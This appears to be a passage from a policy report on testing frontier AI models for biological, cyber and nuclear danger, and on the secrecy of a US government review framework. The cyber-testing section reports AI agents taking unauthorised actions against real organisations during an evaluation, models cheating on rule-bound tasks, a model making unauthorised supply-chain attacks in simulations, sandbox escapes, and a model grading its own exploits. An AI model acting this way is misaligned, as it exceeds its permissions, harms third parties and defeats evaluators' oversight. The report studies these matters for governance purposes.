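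Part of the benefit on computer tasks may also come from help with finding information. On one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with models then scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the models seemed to add little. This is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

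The difficulty of laboratory work may not protect against misuse permanently. Active Site's researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants were new to biology, and many were also new to getting help from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but it could check this only for growing cells, and few of its participants had much experience. The review also cites AI agents that beat the median expert at programming laboratory equipment. If machines do more of the physical work, laboratory results may become more like the results on computers.

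### What makes the trials hard to run

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 studies, six of them in biology. The median study had about 110 participants. The interviewees agreed on many of the problems, but only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their internal trials.

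A company can alter a model while a trial is under way, whereas a drug trial tests a fixed substance. One interviewee, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If only some participants get the new version, the comparison between groups becomes unreliable. If everyone with access gets it at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of two models. This happened in the Active Site trial, where OpenAI released GPT-5 about six weeks after the start and participants could use it for the remaining two weeks.

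Paskov and colleagues describe a simple remedy, in which companies guarantee researchers a fixed version of the model for the length of the study. That version may be out of date by the time the results are published. Active Site's results appeared in February 2026, six months after its last session. For a safety decision, a government would ideally have a trial of the model that is about to be released, but an eight-week trial would delay most releases.

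Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. Search engines now include AI answers, and some studies give the comparison group a basic search engine while others give it better software or a human expert. One interviewee described a "boiling frog" problem, in which a moving baseline hides gradual increases. Interviewees wanted researchers to agree on standard sets of tools for comparison groups and to state which older technology they are measuring against. A trial could include one comparison group with no AI, to measure total uplift, and another with the best model already available, to measure what the new release would add. The extra group would make an already expensive trial cost more.

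People in the comparison group may also cheat by using a chatbot on their phones, which makes the model look less helpful than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. If a quarter of the comparison group uses a model, its success rate rises to 12.5% and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. Interviewees suggested locked-down laptops, separate rooms, and an "amnesty" at the end that lets participants admit to cheating without losing their pay. When Active Site asked, four of the 76 people in its internet group said they had occasionally used AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Bonuses for good results make participants more like a motivated attacker but also give them a reason to cheat.

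Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. Those who expect the model to help may try harder, and those without it may give up sooner. In Active Site's trial, participants who used the internet without a model became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while those who had models became less impressed. Researchers can hide who was in which group from the people who mark the results, but that doesn't affect how hard participants try.

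Skill at using AI varies between people and rises over time. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model at first but perhaps to succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can test this skill at recruitment, balance it between groups, provide training, or adjust for it afterwards. The right choice depends on who the trial is meant to represent. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use the model, so a trial that provides four hours of training could underestimate the uplift. But in Active Site's trial, the participants who used models most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them least, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

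Trials rely on students and safe stand-in tasks, and each follows only one route to the goal. An interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Paskov and colleagues report several suggestions for making safe tasks more informative. Research groups could build a shared library of tasks, which would spread the cost and let different trials use the same ones, but it would need good security to keep the tasks from leaking. Before a trial, researchers could also ask experts and officials how well the task represents the real danger and what they would conclude from each possible result, so that it would be harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later by saying the task was unrealistic.

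Finally, readers often can't tell what a company did in its trial. One interviewee complained that the documents published with new models don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Three of the 16 studies were never expected to be made public. The interviewees preferred to publish what is safe and show the rest to vetted readers. Even a fully published trial would not be easy to repeat on the next model, since researchers would have to recruit new participants each time. For this reason, Paskov and colleagues advise governments to look for agreement between several studies of different kinds before relying on any of them.

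### Towards common rules

NIST published its own initial public draft on uplift trials, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. Comments are open until 22 February, so American evaluators do not yet have a settled standard.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed proposal, with 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It begins by calling for a clear definition of "uplift". RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance, UK AISI for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI at times for the improvement of one model over another. Officials therefore cannot directly compare uplift figures that rely on these different meanings.

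Many of the guidelines, such as fixing the model version and monitoring whether people follow the rules, address the problems that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described. Others concern what a study may claim. A trial of students on a short artificial task can support claims only about students on that task, and Kelly and colleagues want researchers to state such limits explicitly. They also prefer researchers to report an effect's size and confidence interval rather than just whether it is significant, and Active Site's result shows why.

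They also recommend replacing the usual significance level of 5% with 0.5% for new claims that AI causes an effect, which fits safety testing less well. The change would prevent many false discoveries, but trials would miss real uplift more often unless they had about 60% more participants. Most of science treats a false discovery as the worse mistake, but missing a real effect could be much worse when the question is whether a model helps people make weapons. A government might therefore sensibly act on weaker evidence. It could also reverse the burden of proof by deciding beforehand how much uplift it would tolerate and asking the developer for a trial whose interval is entirely below that level.

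Kelly and colleagues would also tie the strength of a claim to how far others can check it. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At the next, they share their data and code. At the level after that, an independent party confirms that the code produces the published results and that the researchers registered their plans before collecting data. Sharing everything from a trial about weapons would be unwise, because the records include the model's most useful answers. But a government testing body with its own biologists and statisticians could check the companies' internal trials in confidence.

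## Tests of cyber ability

A model's hacking ability is easier to test directly than its ability to help with a biological weapon, because the model can attempt the attack itself. Testers build a sealed copy of a program or network and hide a secret string of characters, called a *flag*, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model then works without human help, and software checks whether it has found the flag. Testers don't have to recruit volunteers or invent a harmless substitute for the task, and they can repeat the attack as often as their budget allows.

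Both the sealed test environment and the automatic check can fail. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a study in which the institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models cyber tasks with clear rules, and all five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. A flag obtained this way may not show the skill that the testers wanted to measure, although a real attacker would care little how the model got it. Testers therefore have to check how a model succeeded as well as whether it did.

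### Single puzzles

The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. Each puzzle is a small, self-contained system with a weakness, and it tests a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The score is the average success rate over several attempts.

UK AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 of them to compare models over time, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Eighteen of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten.

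No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. There are few expert tasks, but their small number can't explain a rise this large.

Puzzles are now too easy to distinguish between the best models. The security company Irregular, which tests models for their developers, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 22 puzzles. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 at least once. Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting software flaws, but scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as the 51% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

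### Flaws in real software

A more realistic test uses flaws that researchers found in real programs and developers have since fixed. The tester gives the model the unfixed version of a program and asks for a working *exploit*, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow.

Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which has 41 such flaws, all from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test scores models on 16 milestones, from making the program crash to making it run the attacker's own code. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model reached an average of 11.8 milestones and produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs.

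Partial credit can give a government earlier warning than pass-or-fail scoring. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it didn't produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models produced about 20 on average. If only complete exploits counted, Kimi K3 would score the same as a model that couldn't do the task at all, but it earned 32% of the available credit. The best open-weight model a month earlier had earned 24%.

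Anthropic and Mozilla built a similar test from flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that limits the damage when an attacker takes over part of the program. A real attacker would have to get past the sandbox too, so the 98% success rate doesn't mean the model could take over an ordinary user's computer that often. The score is also close to the maximum, and Anthropic had already retired another benchmark, CyberGym, because its scores were too close to the maximum.

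ExploitGym, a newer public benchmark with 869 known flaws, leaves more room to measure improvement, but its check on successes is less reliable. Models sometimes break in through a flaw other than the intended one, so an AI judge reviews each success. In Anthropic's tests, the judge was the same model that had made the attempt, so it might have graded its own attempts too leniently.

Finding a new flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and a single score can hide the difference. One of Anthropic's internal tests has roughly 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and gives the model no clues about where to look. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Opus 5 (79.4%). But it achieved the top score for exploitation on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. A government that tracked only how often models found flaws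 would have seen no progress. Anthropic says the next version, Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on current commercial and open-source products. Testers set a goal but plant no weakness, and they may not know whether a way in exists. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the products' makers.

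Irregular grouped these challenges by expected difficulty, which proved hard to predict. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). Neither model solved any in the Elite group. A threshold based on "hard" targets would therefore depend heavily on who rated the targets and on whether those targets were also hard for the model being tested.

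### Simulated networks

A real intruder usually has to complete many steps in sequence, moving from one machine to the next and recovering from mistakes. To measure whether a model can do this, testers use a *cyber range*, a simulated network with a route from a starting point to a final goal. They record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the goal.

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates the 32-step attack on a company network mentioned earlier. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. A newer range, "Doing Life", resembles "The Last Ones" but adds basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine.

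| Model | Results published | The Last Ones solved | Other ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Did not solve Cooling Tower |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Reached step 22 of 23 on Doing Life; did not solve Cooling Tower |
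| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | None reported |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps across its first ten attempts, six more than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. When AISI tested a later version, the number of full solves doubled. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI cites this as evidence that capability can jump without a new release. Testing an early version may therefore understate the capability of the model customers eventually receive. The same post reports three solves for GPT-5.5, one more than the count Anterola and colleagues used when they proposed a common threshold.

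Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. Six solves out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and eight out of ten with about 44% to 97%. UK AISI sensibly described Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on this cyber range, even though Opus 5 had the most solves. The institute's findings, which Anthropic reproduced in its July report on Opus 5, also show that newer models don't improve evenly. By then, only Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower, while the newer Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had not.

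Failures on a range can also mislead. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment, so the result showed almost nothing about its ability to attack that equipment. Reporting the step at which each attempt stopped helps readers avoid misreading such failures.

Irregular has its own set of ten long scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of them at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

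In its newest published work on GPT-6 Astra, from September, UK AISI studied what the model does without permission. AISI reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Cyber range tests don't measure this tendency, because the testers tell the model to attack.

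### How long a task a model can finish

Success rates on different tests are hard to combine into a trend, especially when testers keep replacing the easy tests. UK AISI therefore also measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which may be very different from the time the model takes.

The institute begins by giving each of its puzzles a human completion time. It timed experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. A simple version of such a curve is:

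p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t, T₅₀ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, T₈₀ = T₅₀ / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a horizon is hard to interpret unless the tester also states the success rate used.

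UK AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the model should succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble the institute's puzzles and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

Estimates of progress have changed quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gave the same rate for performance in some areas. By February 2026, the institute estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Doubling every eight months means nearly threefold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means nearly sixfold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

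The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When the institute left out one model at a time, the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research organisation METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Software work is broader than hacking, so METR's figure only partly confirms the estimate.

The estimates for the latest models are much less certain, because the tasks are no longer long enough to test them. Only six of the institute's puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If a model never fails the longest tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is long but cannot measure how long. It is also unclear whether the two models represent a faster trend or a single jump.

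In their assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI combined tests in another way, placing models on a common scale based on which tasks each one solved and how hard those tasks were. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), a model 400 points higher would solve it about 71% of the time (odds of 2.5). The scale allows comparisons between models that have taken different tests, but a score based on a narrow set of tasks is less reliable. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than those of the other models.

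### Computing budget and tools

All of these results depend on how much computing power the testers let the model use. With more, a model can investigate more possibilities, check its work and start again after a mistake. UK AISI limited its horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new models, but this made the newer ones look weaker than they were.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly two hours to 14. The longest puzzle was only 12 hours long, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. Even so, an official who saw only the two-hour figure would greatly underestimate what the model could do.

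A low token limit hurts performance most on longer tasks, because the computing a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a human would take. About 8% of the institute's puzzles took the model at least 10 million tokens to solve, and no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. A model may therefore fail a long task only because the testers stopped it too early.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. Newer models make better use of extra computing, so the recent trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of four months at the smaller budget would be about two and a half months at the larger one. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a minimum estimate of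 the model's ability.

Criminals can afford large token budgets. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. At $85 a run, a model that succeeded once in ten attempts would cost an attacker about $850 per success. An attacker who can keep trying may not care much about reliability, unless a failed attempt alerts the victim.

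Even small changes to the software around a model can affect its score, but published tests often use a simple version. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1's average rose from 11.8 to 12.6 milestones when the testers' software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early.

### From a score to a real attack

UK AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts inside the network, and the designers know that a route to its goal exists. The ranges record actions that would set off an alarm, but there are no defenders to respond, so these actions don't hinder the model. The institute therefore concludes only that models such as Mythos Preview and Opus 5 can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have access.

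The finding is still serious because many real networks are small and weakly defended. The institute builds its ranges around common problems, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for a small business with nobody watching its systems.

There is less evidence about well-defended targets. Models have come within a step of finishing Doing Life, so antivirus software and better settings alone may not stop them. But GPT-6 Astra scored hardly any higher than its predecessor on evasion, though it was much better at breaking in. If that pattern holds against human defenders, gains on undefended ranges will overstate the added danger to organisations with good security teams. UK AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and incident response. In the meantime, it could publish how many alarms each attempt would have set off and when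 the first would have come, to give a rough idea of how long defenders would have had to react.

The tests also can't show whether an attacker or a defender would gain more from the same skill. In a two-week exercise, AISI used frontier models to look for setup mistakes in its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Anthropic tries to favour defenders by allowing Opus 5 users to search for flaws in source code but not in finished programs, since attackers often lack the source code. But this does less to protect open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

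Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that security could become a matter of spending. If a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone pays for computing, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them. The argument fits the results on computing budgets but leaves out repair. Finding a flaw doesn't protect a defender until someone has written and installed a fix, because an attacker needs only one open flaw.

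Test results are less encouraging for repair than for attack. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes a November 2026 test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on coding tasks. The model's solutions passed the functional checks in 64.8% of cases but the security checks in only 36.9%, about the same as the previous version. The testers also discarded 63 solutions because the model had memorized the published fix during training. Attack tests based on old flaws could have the same problem, because details of those flaws are often public.

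A threshold tied to one of these tests can go out of date quickly. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment in the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 solved it once, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the proposal by Anterola and colleagues, that single solve would trigger stronger safeguards, but Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's parameters, which would let users remove them. Although Kimi K3 crossed the proposed threshold, it reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

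Developers may also cross a cyber threshold without meaning to. UK AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If a government sets a threshold when the first closed model reaches it, anyone may be able to download a similar model four to seven months later.

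Thresholds worded more generally last longer, but it is harder to tell when a model has crossed them. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, but its separate compliance framework has two tiers. The upper tier requires fully autonomous operations and the development of new offensive capabilities. In September Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but said it was getting closer to the upper one. Tests built on known flaws can't show whether a model is inventing anything new. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to well-protected systems, while Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Both could be right if they differ on where well protected ends and fully hardened begins.

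The US government's cyber threshold relies on classified tests, so outsiders can't check whether it has fallen behind in the same way. Opus 5 was already one step from the end of Doing Life in July, so that test may be a poor replacement for The Last Ones in a public threshold.

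## Classified testing: nuclear knowledge and the US cyber threshold

Governments keep some tests secret because the right answers are sensitive. A marking guide for an exam on nuclear weapons would list the correct answers, which would be valuable to anyone trying to build a weapon. Detailed results could help them too. If a government revealed that a model had answered a particular question correctly, anyone able to ask the model that question would get an answer that government experts had in effect confirmed.

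American law adds another obstacle to testing AI models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as classifying information about the weapons' design and manufacture from the moment anyone produces it, unless officials have declassified it. Under that reading, a physicist at an AI company could create classified information by writing a hard question about weapon design and its correct answer. SecureBio's specialists could write virology questions from ordinary laboratory experience, but a private organisation can't safely do the same for nuclear weapons. People with security clearances have to write the questions and grade the answers, on computers approved for classified material.

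The case for secrecy is different in cyber tests. Public tests mostly use flaws that developers have already fixed, and some models have memorised the fixes. A classified test could use unfixed flaws or copies of real military networks, which nobody could responsibly publish. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data.

### Nuclear knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, employs the experts needed to test AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic began working with the agency in April 2024. NNSA specialists questioned a Claude model in a classified environment, looking for answers that could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic disclosed the exercise later that year but did not disclose the findings.

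The partners have been more open about a safeguard they built together. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a *classifier*, a separate AI program that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with the company. In a preliminary test on about 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%. Anthropic has since used it to monitor real conversations with Claude.

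That accuracy figure is hard to apply to real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are worrying. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. But even if all 300 test prompts had been harmless and none had been flagged, the true false-alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate the classifier would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and only about one flag in 100 would be for a worrying one. The real rate may be far lower, but a test of 300 prompts is too small to show it.

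The figure also measures only the classifier's performance. A classifier could score 96% however much or little the model behind it knew about nuclear weapons, so the score is not evidence that the model lacks nuclear capability, though readers could easily mistake it for that.

The CSIS paper argued that the need for fissile material and large facilities limits what any model could do for a novice. That argument doesn't depend on testing. A government could learn from a classified test that a model gives real help to a state with its own scientists, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. It is also unclear how a company would respond to such a finding. Of the three company policies compared earlier, only Google's has a threshold that covers nuclear weapons.

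### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The US government's classified cyber testing has a public legal basis. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for early access to models. These three agencies lead the work but had to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

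A model that reaches the benchmarking process's threshold is a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers "as appropriate".

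A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before everyone else to strengthen their defences.

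The order's 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft called for a 90-day review.

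Crossing the threshold does not oblige a developer to do anything. The order requires no extra safeguards for a covered model and sets no level at which the government should oppose its release. Section 3 states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. In effect, the threshold identifies models that officials want to examine, as a compute threshold does, but it is based on measured ability instead of compute.

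A month after the signing, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that the review could miss a dangerous model if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Thirty days should be enough for automated cyber tests, but not for a trial like Active Site's eight-week laboratory study. The service also said that the order left the resources for benchmarking unclear, and that storing sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract hackers.

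The order covers only cyber ability. A model that gave dangerous help with nuclear or biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not meet the threshold, so any classified testing for nuclear or biological risks has to be done under other arrangements, such as NNSA's work with Anthropic or the TRAINS taskforce.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with selected companies. The same day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. The order does not require publication.

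Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If this account is right, a benchmark score alone may not determine whether a model is covered, and officials have more room for judgement than the order's description of a threshold suggests.

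The framework also leaves out open models and says explicitly that it does not restrict them after release. The exclusion has a practical reason, since officials can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. But a review before release would be most useful for these models, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. Kimi K3 would fall outside the framework's definition however well it scored on the classified tests.

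During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This should make the results more accurate, because a model can improve late in its development, as Mythos Preview did between UK AISI's two tests. But a late test leaves less time to fix a problem and comes too late to prevent an incident during internal testing, like the Hugging Face break-in.

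The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* the basic matters that were unclear at that time, including whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters particularly for Britain, because UK AISI depends on voluntary access to unreleased American models.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued for it on 1 September, as described in its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group and the government reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

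Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records it found. The government is withholding all 60 pages in full.

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, and protection of internal deliberations or legal advice |
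| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Protection of internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

In the index, the earliest message about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were helping to decide who could use an unreleased model before they had finished writing the rules. The framework is only seven pages long, which suggests that most of the technical detail is elsewhere, presumably in the classified benchmark. When asked for records of the programme's legal authority, the government pointed to the draft order, and the index lists no separate legal opinion.

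The national security claim seems to conflict with an earlier description of the framework. In early August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified but the framework as unclassified. The government now cites an exemption for properly classified information and argues in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Either the earlier description was wrong or officials have since classified at least part of the text. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons, and the text was still secret.

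### How voluntary the review is

How much the secrecy matters depends partly on whether a developer can refuse the review and, under the order, it can. According to Just Security, section 3 gives up a power the president never had, because the president could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

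Critics reply that the government can apply pressure without a licensing law. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created "de facto involuntary licensing". It cited two events from that month. The administration had acted to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Fable action more narrowly, as a ban on use by foreigners. After the framework was finished, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only.

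Both June events came before the framework existed, so they can't show how officials apply it. But they show that a developer has reasons to cooperate that the order doesn't mention. A company that depends on government goodwill may treat a request for early access almost as an instruction. According to Gizmodo, the same administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

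If so, the level of the threshold matters a great deal. A covered model may reach customers weeks or months after an uncovered one, and officials help choose who gets it first. Protect Democracy objects that the executive branch is in effect deciding which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. If companies really could decline, a badly set threshold would mostly waste the time of those that volunteered.

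### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Few critics want the government to publish everything. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to release the framework. They accepted that parts of it might need to stay secret, but argued that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen.

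The case for secrecy is much stronger for the test tasks than for a general description of the threshold. Publishing the tasks would ruin them, because developers could train on them and attackers might learn about unpatched flaws. OpenAI publishes a general description of its own Critical level without helping anyone hack. A more exact description could still reveal to foreign governments what the NSA considers difficult, or let developers aim just below the threshold. But the developers best placed to do that are the ones in the programme, and officials may already share assessments with them.

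The secrecy of the procedure is the hardest to explain. Rules on who reviews a model, how long they have, how a developer can contest a decision and what happens to the model afterwards would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer. If the government fears that publishing its security arrangements would help someone steal a model, it could remove those passages and release the rest. Its lawyers maintain that no part of the seven pages can be released separately.

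Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework with bank regulation, in which outside auditors must know how regulators define a violation. In its bank stress tests, the Federal Reserve has long published the economic scenarios and each bank's results, but withheld much of its own modelling so that banks could not tailor their accounts to it. AI testers could similarly publish the rules and the outcome but withhold the tasks.

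Without such disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. If the NSA designated no models for six months, that could mean that no model had become dangerous, that the threshold was too high, or that the testers had allowed too little computing power. Because cyber scores depend heavily on the token budget, two careful agencies could test the same model and disagree about whether it was covered. A classified threshold can also go out of date as quickly as a public one, and nobody outside the programme would know whether the NSA had updated the benchmark.

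Secrecy also makes it hard to show that officials treat companies equally. If two similar models came up for review and only one was designated, its developer could face a costly delay and a competitor could benefit. Even if the test results justified the decision, a government that had recently been in a public dispute with one of the developers would have difficulty proving that without a published rule. Smaller companies are at a further disadvantage because they can't prepare for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Congress has the same problem as it considers whether to write a testing system into law.

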